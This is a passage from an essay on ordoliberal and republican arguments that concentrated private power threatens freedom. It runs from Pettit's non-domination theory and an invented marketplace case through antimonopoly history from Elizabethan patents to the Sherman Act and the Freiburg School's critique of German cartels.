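# Concentrated private power as a threat to freedom: ordoliberal and republican arguments

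## What it means to say that private power threatens freedom

Private power is the ability of a firm, a group of firms or some other non-state body to set terms that others must in practice accept. Most complaints about it concern its effects, such as high prices, low wages or poor service. Writers in two traditions, ordoliberalism and republicanism, have also argued that a firm with enough power over people makes them unfree, even if it raises no prices and harms no one. Ordoliberalism is a German school of liberal thought that grew up around the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm at Freiburg in the 1930s. Its members hold that the state must set and enforce rules that keep markets competitive. Republicanism here means a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, and is unrelated to the American Republican Party.

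The claim that private power threatens freedom depends on an idea of freedom as something other than being left alone. Anyone who equates the two will find the claim hard to accept, because a firm that leaves people alone seems to take nothing from them.

### Interference and domination

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of the idea that freedom is the absence of interference. I am free, he wrote, to the degree that "no man or body of men interferes with my activity". *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021) is an imagined conversation in which a student quotes this line to Philip Pettit, the philosopher who revived the republican view with the historian Quentin Skinner. Pettit read and approved the lines Mantzavinos gave him. They start by discussing Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald, a young banker, has enormous legal power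 over his wife Nora but dotes on her and denies her nothing except macaroons. By Berlin's definition, Nora is about as free as anyone could wish. Pettit thinks she is not free at all in relation to Torvald, because she can do as she likes only as long as his goodwill lasts.

Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors, and insisted that all of them must be open, including the ones a person does not want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts this but argues that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, because people then go through only with his permission. On this view, freedom as non-domination, you are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in your important choices at will, whether or not they use it.

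On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that (1) it can interfere with the other, (2) its power to do so is arbitrary, and (3) that power covers some of the choices open to the other. Interference covers more than force and, in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening any of these.

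"Arbitrary" causes the most confusion. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. Power is arbitrary in his sense when it is unchecked, whether or not the holder uses it badly. A landlord who may evict tenants on a whim has arbitrary power even if every eviction so far had a good reason. A tax inspector who makes a foolish ruling has misused a power, but that power is not arbitrary if a tribunal can overturn the ruling. If "arbitrary" meant "unjustified", a firm could answer the charge of domination by pointing to its good behaviour. On Pettit's reading it cannot, because its power is still unchecked.

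The definition would condemn almost everyone if it covered every choice, so Pettit limits it to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. His list includes speech, association, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. To decide how much protection these need, he proposes the "eyeball test": people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Local standards settle what counts as a good reason, and mere shyness does not count. The test tolerates differences of wealth, and it does not demand protection against trivial penalties. (The 2026 paper answers the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who would put subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy, in domination's place.)

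In his reply to Mantzavinos, Pettit observes that a market contract both sides signed willingly can still give one of them a master if it later becomes much harder for that person to leave. His stock example is a worker without a union in a time of high unemployment, who keeps quiet about treatment that would normally bring a complaint, even if the employer makes no threats.

### A marketplace with a low fee

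An invented case illustrates the differences. A town has 200 sellers, and one online marketplace hosts 180 of them. It charges 5 per cent of sales, while similar marketplaces elsewhere charge 8. Its terms let the owner expel anyone without giving a reason, but so far the owner has expelled nobody.

A seller with sales of $100,000 a year who pays $60,000 for her goods and $5,000 for the fee keeps $35,000. If she could sell only a tenth as much off the marketplace, she would keep $4,000.

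Two variations on this case each change one fact. In the first, a rival marketplace opens and charges 6 per cent, and she would keep sales of $95,000 if she moved there. In the second, there is no rival, but a new law gives sellers a right of appeal against expulsion.

| | She keeps now | She keeps if expelled | Cost of expulsion | Fee at which she would leave | Who decides on expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
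| Original case | $35,000 | $4,000 | $31,000 | 36% | The owner alone |
| A rival appears | $35,000 | $32,300 | $2,700 | 7.7% | The owner alone |
| An appeal right | $35,000 | $4,000 | $31,000 | 36% | The owner, subject to an outside panel |

A regulator who looks only at price would find nothing wrong in any row. The 90 per cent share might prompt an inquiry, but sellers pay less than the going rate. American antitrust has leaned towards this kind of test for decades under the consumer welfare standard, which prohibits only conduct that harms buyers through price, output, quality or innovation.

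Someone who counts only actual interference also finds nothing wrong, since nobody has lost a place. Some would find nothing wrong even after an expulsion. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that a choice stays voluntary when other people narrowed the alternatives by acting within their rights, and an owner who closes an account under the agreed terms is arguably doing that. If only actual interference counts, the appeal right even looks like a small loss of freedom, because the new law restricts the owner without removing any interference the sellers had faced.

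By Pettit's definition, the original owner dominates the seller, because the owner can interfere with how she earns her living and no one can check the decision. She stands to lose 31,000 a year, so she has reason to stay on good terms with the owner. If the owner backs a candidate for mayor, she may hesitate to put up a poster for the other one. The fee is also low only because the owner chooses to keep it low, and it could rise to nearly 36 per cent before she would do better by leaving.

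Domination comes in degrees, and the rival greatly reduces it, though she still has no say in anything. Expulsion would now cost her $2,700, which is unpleasant but perhaps not enough to keep her quiet, and she would leave if the fee rose much above 7 per cent. Domination would increase again if the two owners merged or shared a blacklist.

The appeal right works differently, and its effect depends heavily on its details. Pettit sets three preconditions for contesting government decisions: a basis for the challenge, a channel for making it, and a forum that can hear it and settle a response. In the marketplace, these would be published grounds for expulsion, a procedure that sellers can afford, and a panel that the owner does not control. An appeal to the owner's own staff would leave the owner's power about the same. With an independent panel, the seller is better off at once, even if she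 never appeals. Pettit compares such safeguards to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not the disease ever arrives. He also does not count the law as a loss of freedom for the owner, provided that citizens share control over the state that made it.

The right to appeal covers only expulsion. The owner can still raise the fee towards 36 per cent or push the seller's goods to the bottom of the search results. Competition weakens all of the owner's powers over the seller, while the right to appeal restricts only one of them, but more thoroughly.

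### Does the probability of interference already cover the loss?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two liberal philosophers, think that nobody needs a second idea of freedom to see what is wrong in the marketplace. They hold that only prevention makes a person unfree. Moen (2020) explains in *The Republican Dilemma* that they accept non-domination as a different concept but deny that the difference matters for judging how free people are or which institutions would make them freer.

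*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) explains Carter and Kramer's measure of a person's overall freedom, which counts the sets of actions that the person could perform together and weights them by the probability that nobody will prevent them. Unused power affects this measure in two ways.

The owner's power to expel a seller affects her freedom in two ways. First, it puts her options at risk. If her chance of expulsion is one in a thousand each year, which among 180 sellers would mean one expulsion every five or six years, her expected loss is $31 a year. Money is a crude measure of lost options, but it gives the scale. Second, the owner's power limits which options she can combine. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either but not both. Similarly, the seller may be free to criticise the owner or to stay on the marketplace, but not to do both.

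Kramer adds a counter-example. A giant, stronger and cleverer than everyone else in her village, could subjugate all of them, but she loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills. The republican seems bound to call the villagers unfree because she still could subjugate them, and Kramer finds that absurd.

Republicans can reasonably reply that an owner is less likely to expel a seller if the owner is kind, but also if the seller flatters the owner. If a prisoner cannot free himself by coming to like prison, it is odd that a seller could free herself by being charming. Kramer can answer part of this, because a seller who has to flatter cannot both stop flattering and stay, and his measure of freedom counts that restriction. His answer seems right wherever the powerful party reacts to what the weaker one does.

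The remaining case is one in which the powerful party would never react. Boccacci borrows an example from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin. In a country without working law, Tania stands in front of the only lift to Sue's flat and could bar the way, but she always steps aside. Sue has as much liberal freedom as she would if Tania did not exist, but less republican freedom. Intuitions about this example differ, and it is hard to see what argument would settle the disagreement. Boccacci's other example is more awkward for the liberals. A slave with an indulgent master and ample resources might be destitute if freed, and face constant interference. By Carter and Kramer's measure, she could be freer as a slave. Boccacci keeps the liberal measure but concludes that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom, even when the amount stays the same.

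Pettit has partly conceded the point about the giant. In his 2024 account, a party's ability to interfere varies with how congenial it finds interfering, so a giant who hates the thought of it dominates less. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the case of Nora, since Torvald's fondness presumably makes interfering uncongenial to him too. Moen goes further and argues that Carter's thesis holds against Pettit's version of republican freedom. He says republicans can escape it only if they stop counting some kinds of interference as a loss of freedom and shape citizens' preferences so that citizens guard against the rest, which he thinks would sacrifice too much pluralism.

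The dispute matters less for private power, because the two measures will usually rank institutions the same way. Companies change hands and managers come under pressure, so a firm's goodwill is rarely as dependable as the giant's. But the measures require different evidence. A regulator who follows Carter and Kramer has to estimate how likely the owner is to expel people and how much fear already affects what sellers do. One who follows Pettit can read the contract, find out what sellers would lose by leaving, and look for a check on the owner's power. The second inquiry is much easier to carry out before anything has gone wrong.

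### Deutscher's thesis about antitrust

Pettit developed his theory of freedom as non-domination in the 1990s, long after most laws against monopolies and cartels (agreements among independent firms to fix prices, quantities or territories) were passed. In *Competition and equality*, the competition lawyer Elias Deutscher argues that earlier defenders of competition already held this idea of freedom. On his reading, Adam Smith and other early defenders of markets valued competition because it freed people from dependence on feudal lords. The senators who debated the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, feared that the trusts would bring back that dependence. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, made a similar case against big business. The ordoliberals wanted a "domination-free economic order" and warned of re-feudalisation. Deutscher claims that all of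 them considered concentrated power wrong in itself, even when it was not abused. He holds that the Chicago School, the economists and lawyers who remade American antitrust from the 1970s, then replaced this idea of freedom with freedom as non-interference.

Deutscher (2024) goes further in a chapter of his later book, *Republican Liberty as the Coupling between Competition and Democracy*, where he calls republican liberty "the only explanatory variable" that can account for the old belief that competition supports democracy and concentration undermines it. According to *Competition Law and Democracy*, Henriques's (2025) review of the book, Deutscher concedes that efficiency may sometimes have to give way to this ideal. In the invented town, that could mean a higher fee.

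The word "only" is hard to justify here, and some of Deutscher's own evidence points both ways. He reports that the senators of 1890 also attacked the trusts for taking money from consumers, especially the poor. A price test can address that complaint without the republican idea of liberty. Talk of liberty and kings does not settle the matter either, since a politician may use such words when the real grievance is the price of sugar.

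The thesis requires evidence that people objected to private power even when it kept prices low and was not abused, and that they wanted to remove or check it even when this saved no one money. It would be weaker if reformers dropped the complaint once prices fell, or if they were content to leave the power in place and punish its misuse.

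## Royal monopolies, the Bank of the United States and the railroads: antimonopoly before 1890

Until late in the nineteenth century, people in England and America mostly used the word "monopoly" for an exclusive privilege granted by a ruler or legislature. Critics said that such grants raised prices and left other people at the holder's mercy, and they rarely separated the two complaints. Only the few disputes in which the two complaints did not go together can test Deutscher's thesis, and other motives complicate nearly all of them.

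### The Queen's playing cards

In 1598 Elizabeth I granted Edward Darcy, a groom of her Privy Chamber, the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards in England, for a rent of 100 marks (about £67) a year. A London haberdasher named Allen sold cards anyway, and Darcy sued him. Edward Coke, who as Attorney-General had argued for Darcy and lost, wrote the best-known account of the judgment in Darcy v. Allen, *The Case of Monopolies*.

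Darcy's lawyers argued that cards were "things of vanity" that wasted the time of servants and apprentices, and that since the Queen could ban them, she could also permit them on any terms she liked. In 1602 (some writers say 1603) the judges ruled that the sole right of making cards was "utterly void". Coke lists three harms that come with every monopoly: the price rises, because a sole seller "may and will make the price as he pleases"; the quality falls; and craftsmen who had lived by the trade end up in "idleness and beggary".

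A modern competition authority could assess price and quality, but the loss of livelihood is closer to the republican complaint. Coke supports it with Deuteronomy, which forbids a lender to take a man's millstones in pledge because he lives by them. He also cites a decision of 1599 against the Merchant Taylors' Company, which had ordered its members to have half their cloth dressed by clothworkers who belonged to the company. The judges struck down the order because every subject was free to choose who dressed his cloth, and in Coke's account nobody asked whether the company's clothworkers charged more.

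Conditions on the use of a monopoly could not justify it either. Coke calls it "mere folly" to expect moderation in wickedness. But his reason, that the holder "regards only his private benefit", is a prediction that the holder will abuse the monopoly. He does not consider a monopolist who sold good cards at a low price.

The judgment may have been narrower than Coke's report of it. A note printed with the report says that people who attended the court knew the judges had said nothing about the import licence, although Coke has them ruling on it. Crane and Novak (2023), in *Democracy and the American Antimonopoly Tradition*, think the real issue was whether the power to grant monopolies belonged to the Crown or to Parliament. By their account, Parliament itself granted a playing-card monopoly a few years later.

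The law that followed supports them. It outlawed courtiers' monopolies but left those of merchants alone. The *Statute of Monopolies 1623* (1624 by the modern calendar) voided all grants for the "sole" buying, selling, making or using of anything. It exempted monopolies that Parliament itself had granted, and the privileges of London, other chartered towns, guilds and merchant companies. Inventors could hold a monopoly for 14 years, provided they did not raise prices at home or hurt trade. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624*, adds that printing, gunpowder and cannon were also exempt, and that the Act mostly restated what the courts had already said.

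### Merchants, dyers and Levellers

Those exemptions make it harder to see the campaign against patents as a stand for liberty, because many of the campaigners were guilds. Paterson, in *‘Bloodsuckers of the Commonwealth’*, a study of petitions against monopolies between 1590 and 1625, found that London's companies guarded their own exclusive rights while resenting courtiers who intruded on their trades. After James I chartered a Starchmakers' Company in 1607, the Grocers petitioned against it, and both sides claimed to speak for the commonwealth. Paterson regards the high political language in such petitions as a bargaining strategy.

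She also describes a case that comes close to the test. In 1604 James gave Sir Arthur Aston and his partners the exclusive right to import logwood, which dyers used to colour cloth. The Dyers' Company complained so persistently that the Lord Treasurer ordered its members to stop troubling the king. The Crown reissued the grant in November 1605 because Aston's charges had been too high, but the Dyers went on petitioning against logwood monopolies for the rest of the reign. They probably objected to more than the charges, although later grants also brought new duties that gave them cause to complain.

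The Levellers, a radical movement of the 1640s based among London tradesmen and soldiers, attacked the merchant companies that Parliament had spared, chiefly the Merchant Adventurers. In *The Merchant Adventurers complain that they are mistreated and disparaged in Hamburg*, a note on a petition of 1651, Lewis explains that this company alone could export undyed woollen cloth to the coast between the Somme and the northern tip of Denmark. Clothworkers who never dealt with the company still depended on it to get their cloth abroad.

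In 1647 the Levellers' Large Petition called the Merchant Adventurers' monopoly a "great abridgement of the liberties of the people" and asked the Commons to dissolve the company permanently. The House had the hangman burn the petition. Walwyn reprinted it in *Gold tried in the fire, or the burnt petitions revived* and blamed its defeat partly on the "monopolising merchants" among the House's members. The *Petition of January, 1648* declared that restrictions on trade destroy "not only Liberty but property", and demanded that monopolists pay reparations and lose the right to hold any office.

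The Levellers complained about privilege, lost livelihoods and political influence, and hardly mentioned the price of cloth. Not all of them were excluded competitors, since Walwyn was himself a Merchant Adventurer. They wanted the same law for everyone. The Agreement of the People, which army agents proposed in November 1647, provided that no charter, birth or estate could exempt anyone from ordinary legal proceedings (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *An Anthology of Leveller Tracts*, 2016). Other critics of the companies explicitly used the language of dependence. *A plea for free-mens liberties*, an anonymous 1646 pamphlet against the merchants who controlled the Baltic trade, warns on its title page that their monopoly tends to the nation's "ruine and vassalage".

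### How trade dissolved the lords' power

The Levellers had asserted that monopoly and liberty conflict. Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), explained how markets could free people from a master. A feudal lord grew far more food than his family could eat and had little to buy with the surplus, so he used it to feed retainers. They obeyed him because they depended on him for food, and tenants he could evict at will obeyed him for much the same reason.

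Then merchants offered the lord luxuries. Smith says a lord might spend what it cost to keep a thousand men for a year on a pair of diamond buckles, and so lose his authority over them. He dismissed his retainers, and to buy more luxuries he needed higher rents. Tenants would agree to those only in return for long leases, which made them independent too. The craftsman who made the buckles was also freer than a retainer, because he had hundreds of customers and was "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

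On this account, people escape domination by having many others to deal with. This is why Smith, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in her retelling of this history, could see free markets as an egalitarian cause, because abolishing exclusive privileges would increase the number of buyers and sellers. Deutscher stresses that Smith thought such privileges hurt the poor most and violated the sovereign's duty to treat all subjects equally. But this protection from domination fails where there is only one buyer or the buyers act together. Smith knew this, and elsewhere in the book he observes that employers always tacitly combine over wages and can hold out in a dispute far longer than their workers.

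### Cheap tea and a missing clause

The tea crisis of 1773 appears to support the thesis. The East India Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with Asia, was close to bankruptcy and had warehouses full of unsold tea. Parliament let it ship tea directly to America, free of British duty, and sell it through agents it chose. A colonial tax of threepence a pound remained, but the tea would still have undercut what Dutch smugglers sold. In December, colonists in Boston threw 342 chests of the company's tea into the harbour.

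The colonists were rejecting a monopolist that was about to lower the price, but this proves less than it seems to, because they were mainly objecting to a tax imposed by a Parliament for which they could not vote. Smugglers and the merchants whom the company had passed over also stood to lose business. Some protesters feared that the company would raise the price once it had the market to itself, so price was still part of their complaint. The episode does show that Americans no longer thought of monopoly as a vice of kings alone, a point Crane and Novak make about British trade policy generally.

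Some of the founders feared that Congress might grant monopolies, which Maryland's constitution called "contrary to the spirit of a free government". In 1787 James Madison proposed giving Congress the power to charter companies. The proposal failed, but other delegates said that the power over commerce already implied it. George Mason and Elbridge Gerry refused to sign the Constitution partly because they thought it would let Congress grant monopolies. In August 1789 Thomas Jefferson sent Madison a draft clause for the Bill of Rights that would have allowed monopolies only to authors and inventors, for a fixed term.

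No one held a federal monopoly at that point, so no one depended on one or could complain of its prices. Jefferson objected to a power that Congress had not yet used. This is a republican kind of objection, though it was aimed at a legislature rather than a private company. Madison had already answered him in 1788, writing that monopolies are "sacrifices of the many to the few" but that in America the many held power and were unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Congress left the clause out.

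### A bank with the power to ruin others

Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, thought the Second Bank of the United States sacrificed the interests of the many. The Bank was a private corporation, one-fifth owned by the government, with a federal charter that ran from 1816 to 1836. It held the government's deposits without paying interest, and no other bank had a national charter. In the course of business it also collected notes issued by state-chartered banks, and it could demand gold or silver for them at any time.

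Congress voted to renew the Bank's charter in 1832, but Jackson vetoed the bill. His message attacked the Bank's "exclusive privilege" and its "monopoly" of the government's favour. He valued the privilege at $17 million and objected that the stockholders would pay only $3 million for it. He also objected to who might control the Bank, because foreigners held more than $8 million of its stock.

The passage closest to Pettit concerns the state banks. Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, had assured a Senate committee that the Bank could have destroyed nearly any other bank but had injured none. He meant this as a defence, but Jackson used it as an accusation. Most state banks, Jackson wrote, "exist by its forbearance", and he asked what would become of American elections if the Bank used its influence on them. That objection would stand even if Biddle was right that the Bank had injured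 no other bank.

Jackson's 1832 message vetoing the Bank's recharter is the clearest statement of the republican complaint in any antimonopoly dispute before 1890, but some of his allies had much to gain. Many state bankers wanted the federal deposits, and in 1833 Jackson moved the deposits to state banks that his administration picked. The Bank's power over state banks had also kept them from printing too many notes, so Jackson ended that restraint along with the domination he objected to. The charter lapsed in 1836.

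### Powers that nobody had granted

Jackson could end the Bank's power by refusing to sign a renewal of the charter it came from. The railroads and grain elevators of the Midwest were harder to deal with. Railroads had state charters and often public land, but their power over a farmer came mainly from being the only line near the farm. They commonly charged more for a short haul from a town no other railroad served than for a long one between cities where they had competitors.

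In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin limited such charges through laws named after the Grange, a farmers' society founded in 1867. Supporters complained mostly about prices and about railroads' freedom to favour one town over another. The laws left the companies intact. Historians have traced much of the pressure for them to merchants in river towns who were losing trade to Chicago, so the doubt about rival traders applies here too.

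In Munn v. Illinois (1877) the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that capped storage charges at Chicago's grain elevators at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. It upheld the railroad laws the same day. Chief Justice Morrison Waite found that nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed on prices every year. Nearly all the grain of the upper Midwest had to pass through these elevators on its way east, though no legislature had given the firms this position. Waite reasoned that people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it. He admitted that legislatures might abuse this power, but said the remedy was to vote them out.

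Justice Stephen Field dissented because he thought the state could regulate charges only where it had conferred some privilege on the owner. The elevator men had none, he argued, and if Illinois could set their prices, then all business in the state was "at the mercy of a majority of its legislature". Field had also dissented four years earlier in the Slaughter-House Cases, when the Court let Louisiana give one company a 25-year monopoly of the slaughterhouses around New Orleans. The butchers' lawyers had read out Coke's report of Darcy v. Allen, and Crane and Novak describe Field as sympathetic to their appeal. His two dissents were consistent because the older tradition had taught him that monopoly came from government, so when a government fixed prices for private firms, he saw the old threat returning.

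Many lawyers still thought as he did. Crane and Novak report that Thomas Cooley, a leading legal scholar, devoted nine-tenths of an 1878 essay on monopolies to those the state had created. Christopher Tiedeman wrote in 1886 that a man could gain such power without a government privilege or dishonest dealing only in "extraordinarily abnormal cases." People had worried about private wealth before, though. Deutscher points to Thomas More, who complained in *Utopia* (1516) that a few rich men owned so many of England's sheep that they never had to sell before they got their price.

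But the argument against royal patents did not transfer easily to elevators. After a court voided Darcy's patent, any card-maker could start work at once, but cancelling a charter would not have built a second railroad. The elevator owners could say that they had bought and built everything lawfully, so the charge of unfair favour did not apply to them. And only the state was strong enough to check them, though earlier antimonopolists had wanted to keep it weak. Pettit's definition avoids the first two difficulties because it does not depend on where a power came from. It meets Field's objection only if voters control the legislature, which Waite's answer also assumed.

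### Wage-earners, and who counted as independent

The Knights of Labor, a union founded in Philadelphia in 1869, had about 700,000 members by 1886. Its writers, whom historians now call labour republicans, applied the argument to employment. They held that a republic needs citizens who can vote and speak without fear of a superior. People who own a farm or a workshop can do so, but workers without property must sell their labour to someone who owns the means of production, and obey them. These workers can leave one employer only for another, so they depend on employers as a group. Philosophers call this structural domination, meaning subjection that comes from a group's position in the economy rather than from any single master. In 1887 George McNeill, a leader of the Knights, called the conflict between wage labour and republican government "inevitable and irresistible".

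Higher wages or lower prices could not meet this complaint, and the Knights instead asked for cooperatives owned by their workers. This demand is the strongest evidence from the period that some people objected to dependence itself. Most of the cooperatives failed within a few years, and the Knights' membership collapsed after 1886. Later unions kept the antimonopoly language, but according to the legal scholar Kate Andrias, whose work Crane and Novak summarise, the left-leaning ones did not usually want smaller firms; they wanted workers and a more democratic state to constrain existing firms.

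The Knights admitted women and Black workers, which few unions then did, but they also campaigned to keep Chinese workers out of the country. Earlier users of the language had excluded many more people. Jefferson and Jackson owned slaves. The Levellers, who spoke for "free-born" people, did not propose votes for women, and for most of these centuries a married woman in England or America could not own property or make a contract in her own name.

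One may call this hypocrisy and say that the principle is sound and only needs to be applied to everyone, as it is in Pettit's version, Nora included. The historical problem is more serious, because the independence these writers prized was often that of a man who headed a household and commanded its dependants. Jackson saw at once what was wrong when banks existed by another's forbearance, but did not see it on his own plantation. His objection to being dominated does not show that he objected to domination in general.

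On 21 March 1890, Senator John Sherman of Ohio used the old antimonopoly language to argue for his bill against the trusts, the combinations through which firms such as Standard Oil controlled whole industries. He said that if Americans would not endure a king as a political power, they should not endure "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of the necessaries of life, or submit to "an autocrat of trade" who could prevent competition and fix prices. Crane and Novak note that by then Congress no longer had to explain that it meant private monopolies and not public grants.

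Sherman considered the argument that trusts might lower prices through better methods. He replied that in all experience the savings had gone to the producer, and that a trust could cut supply whenever it pleased. He did not claim that a trust's power would be intolerable even if its goods were cheap. The Act Congress passed in July 1890 made it a crime to "monopolize" trade but did not define the word, so the courts had to decide whether the offence was having monopoly power or the way a firm had gained and used it.

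## The German cartels and the Freiburg School's economic constitution

In 1897, seven years after the US Congress outlawed contracts in restraint of trade, Germany's highest court enforced one. Wood-pulp makers in Saxony had formed an association to end what they considered ruinous competition. Each member promised to sell only through a joint sales agency and to pay a penalty for breaking the promise. One member sold directly to paper mills, and the association sued him. He argued that the agreement was void because the Trade Regulation Act of 1869 had opened every trade to everyone, apart from exceptions in the Act itself, and a contract could not take that freedom away.

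Schwartz (1957), in *Antitrust Legislation and Policy in Germany*, explains that the court, the Reichsgericht, considered two questions: whether cartels harmed the public interest that the Act protected, and whether they took away a member's personal liberty in a way the Act forbade. On 4 February 1897 it rejected both complaints and held the member to the contract he had signed. The judges reasoned that the whole economy suffered if prices fell so low that an industry could not operate at a profit. They also reasoned that the legislature had itself raised some prices through tariffs, so producers who combined to stop prices from falling were not generally acting against the public welfare.

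The court could still strike down a cartel that aimed at a monopoly or at exploiting consumers, but it seldom did. Its best-known intervention was against a foreign company. In 1907 a German subsidiary of Standard Oil made an agreement with its largest German competitor that left the competitor a fifth of their joint market. Standard Oil also gained control of the competitor's prices, the right to hire and fire its sales staff, and an option to buy its plant at book value after five years. In 1912 the court released the competitor because the contract restricted it too much. The judges recognized that a firm could contract away its independence. They did not see the same danger in an association of nominal equals, even though a member who wanted to leave would face all the others at once.

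### Three thousand cartels and a weak decree

An Interior Ministry inquiry counted 385 German cartels in 1905. The Federation of German Industries counted 1,500 in 1923, and the government about 3,000 in 1925. Marburg (1964) collects these figures in *Government and Business in Germany* and warns that the earliest may be too low. He also reports that Hermann Levy doubted whether an agreement on room prices among some Black Forest hotels belonged in national statistics. The number of cartels is also a poor measure of their power. Schwartz thinks that very few German cartels ever gained a monopoly and that most existed to protect their members from slumps, since the movement began after the crash of 1873. But some were powerful, such as the cartel of coal producers in north-western Germany, who handed their entire output to one sales company.

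In November 1923, during a hyperinflation that many Germans blamed partly on cartels, Gustav Stresemann's government issued an emergency decree against the abuse of economic power. Cartels remained legal but had to put their agreements in writing, and the economics minister could ask a new Cartel Court to void any that endangered the public. A cartel also needed official permission to organise a boycott, and a member could leave without the usual notice if the cartel unfairly restricted its economic freedom. According to *German Cartel Regulation Under the Decree of 1923* (1936), this right to leave became the most important part of the decree in practice.

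At first the Cartel Court enforced the boycott rule. In February 1927 it refused to let the Stahlwerksverband, the steel producers' association, boycott a firm that would not join. Nearly all iron merchants had accepted the association's rules, but the court gave this no weight because many had done so only for fear of retaliation. In 1935, however, the court held that a cartel must be free to apply all necessary pressure to outsiders who had turned down an invitation to join.

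Kronstein and Leighton (1946), in *Cartel Control*, blame this reversal on the idea of controlling cartels instead of prohibiting them. Officials had to tell good cartels from bad ones without any definition of the public interest. The German state also owned 90 per cent of the aluminium industry, so it profited from the prices it was supposed to supervise. Kronstein worked for the US Justice Department and was arguing for prohibition. The boycott rulings that he and Leighton cite as evidence of the reversal date from 1935 or later, when the Nazis were in power. Their better evidence that the problem began before Nazi rule is a case from June 1932, in which the Reichsgericht refused to review an official order that compelled someone to join a coal cartel.

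On 15 July 1933 the new government passed a compulsory cartel law, which allowed the economics minister to force firms into cartels and to forbid new plants. The minister could now bind firms that, unlike the Saxon pulp maker, had refused to sign a cartel agreement.

### Why a contract may not abolish competition

Franz Böhm had worked on cartels in the Economics Ministry during the 1920s, and in a book of 1933 he attacked the legal doctrine that protected them. In 1936 he, Walter Eucken and the jurist Hans Großmann-Doerth published a manifesto, "Our Task", to introduce a series of books. They complained that German scholars had followed the economist Gustav Schmoller's historical school into treating every problem separately and judging none of them on principle. Instead they wanted lawyers and economists to settle practical questions, in bankruptcy law as much as in cartel law, by reference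 to the economic constitution, the basic rules of economic life that a society chooses politically. (The name "ordoliberalism" came later. Rahtz (2017), in *The Politics of Order*, traces it to a 1950 article by Hero Moeller, who took it from the group's yearbook, *Ordo*.)

Böhm's argument against cartels, as Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every economy runs on rules, and a society can choose them. Markets grew up over centuries without a plan, but how they work depends on the law of property, contract, companies and patents.
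2. When German states abolished feudal and guild privileges in the nineteenth century, they chose an economy based on competition.
3. Competition serves the public because it stops private people from dictating terms to one another. Böhm called it the "most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history".
4. This choice applies to the whole society, as the rules of a game apply to all its players. Some of the players cannot exempt themselves by private agreement.
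5. A cartel is an agreement of exactly that sort, so it has no place in a competitive economy, even if its members signed freely.

The Freiburg School disagreed with the judges of 1897 mostly about the fourth step. The judges let the pulp maker sign away his freedom of trade as if it belonged to him alone. Böhm saw freedom of trade as also a rule that protected the paper mills and anyone who might later want to make pulp, none of whom had signed the agreement. Eucken likewise argued that people may not use their freedom of contract to eliminate freedom of contract.

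The second step is weaker as history. The legislators of 1869 did not mention cartels, and within ten years Germany was raising prices through tariffs, as the judges noticed. Vanberg defends the argument without relying on what anyone decided in the nineteenth century, by asking whether citizens are better off under competitive rules than under any available alternative. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it becomes a claim about what Germany ought to choose, and a judge in 1897 could fairly have replied that this was a matter for the legislature.

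Böhm's position partly meets the test for Deutscher's thesis, because he held that charging a reasonable price did not excuse a cartel. But he also called consumer interests "the sole directly justifiable economic interests". He valued competition both because it benefits buyers and because it takes away power, and he seems not to have expected the two aims to conflict.

### Equal status, and how firms escape it

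Böhm called the society that the reformers had created the private-law society. Everyone in it has the same legal status, and people deal with one another by contract, whereas in the feudal order a person's rights depended on whether he was a lord, a guild master or a serf. The Freiburg group accepted a minimum income for those who could not earn a living, but opposed subsidies for particular industries, because these would bring privilege back.

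The Knights of Labor had already recognized the problem that a mill hand and a mill owner can be equal before the law while the owner gives all the orders. The Freiburg writers knew that no real economy fully met their ideal. On their premises, the remedy is competition among employers, which protects the mill hand only to the extent that it gives him somewhere else to work.

Firms can also gain power by competing. The ordoliberals distinguished competition on performance, in which a firm wins customers by serving them better, from competition by obstruction, in which it prevents rivals from reaching them. The steel association's planned boycott was obstruction, and so is a contract that forbids shops to stock a rival's goods. Böhm thought of economic power as the ability of an inferior supplier to keep customers away from better offers. Price cuts are harder to classify, because a large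 firm that sells below cost serves its customers well at first but may be driving out the rivals who would later have restrained it.

Firms can also ask the state to obstruct their rivals. The ordoliberals feared "refeudalisation", in which the state hands out tariffs, subsidies and protected markets and then comes to depend on those who receive them. Böhm thought lobbying especially tempting because someone who joins a cartel may look like a cheat, whereas someone who lobbies for a tariff asks the government to turn cheating into policy. One privilege can also lead to another, as in the 1897 ruling, where the judges cited protective tariffs as a reason to accept cartels. Eucken believed that in many German industries the cartels would disappear at once if the tariffs were removed.

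Vanberg describes the problem as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party does best by breaking a rule that all would like the others to keep. Suppose ten trades can each lobby for a tariff that earns the protected trade 10, whatever the others do, and costs each of the other nine 2. When all ten have tariffs, each gains 10 from its own and loses 18 from the other nine, leaving it 8 worse off than when nobody had one. Yet a trade that gave up its tariff alone would lose another 10.

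Only the state can hold all ten trades to the rules, and the same state hands out the tariffs. Eucken had already argued in a 1932 essay that the German state was growing both larger and weaker, and the ordoliberals responded with their much-disputed call for a "strong state". Vanberg admits that they never explained in detail what kind of political constitution would keep a government from granting privileges.

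### Eucken's principles

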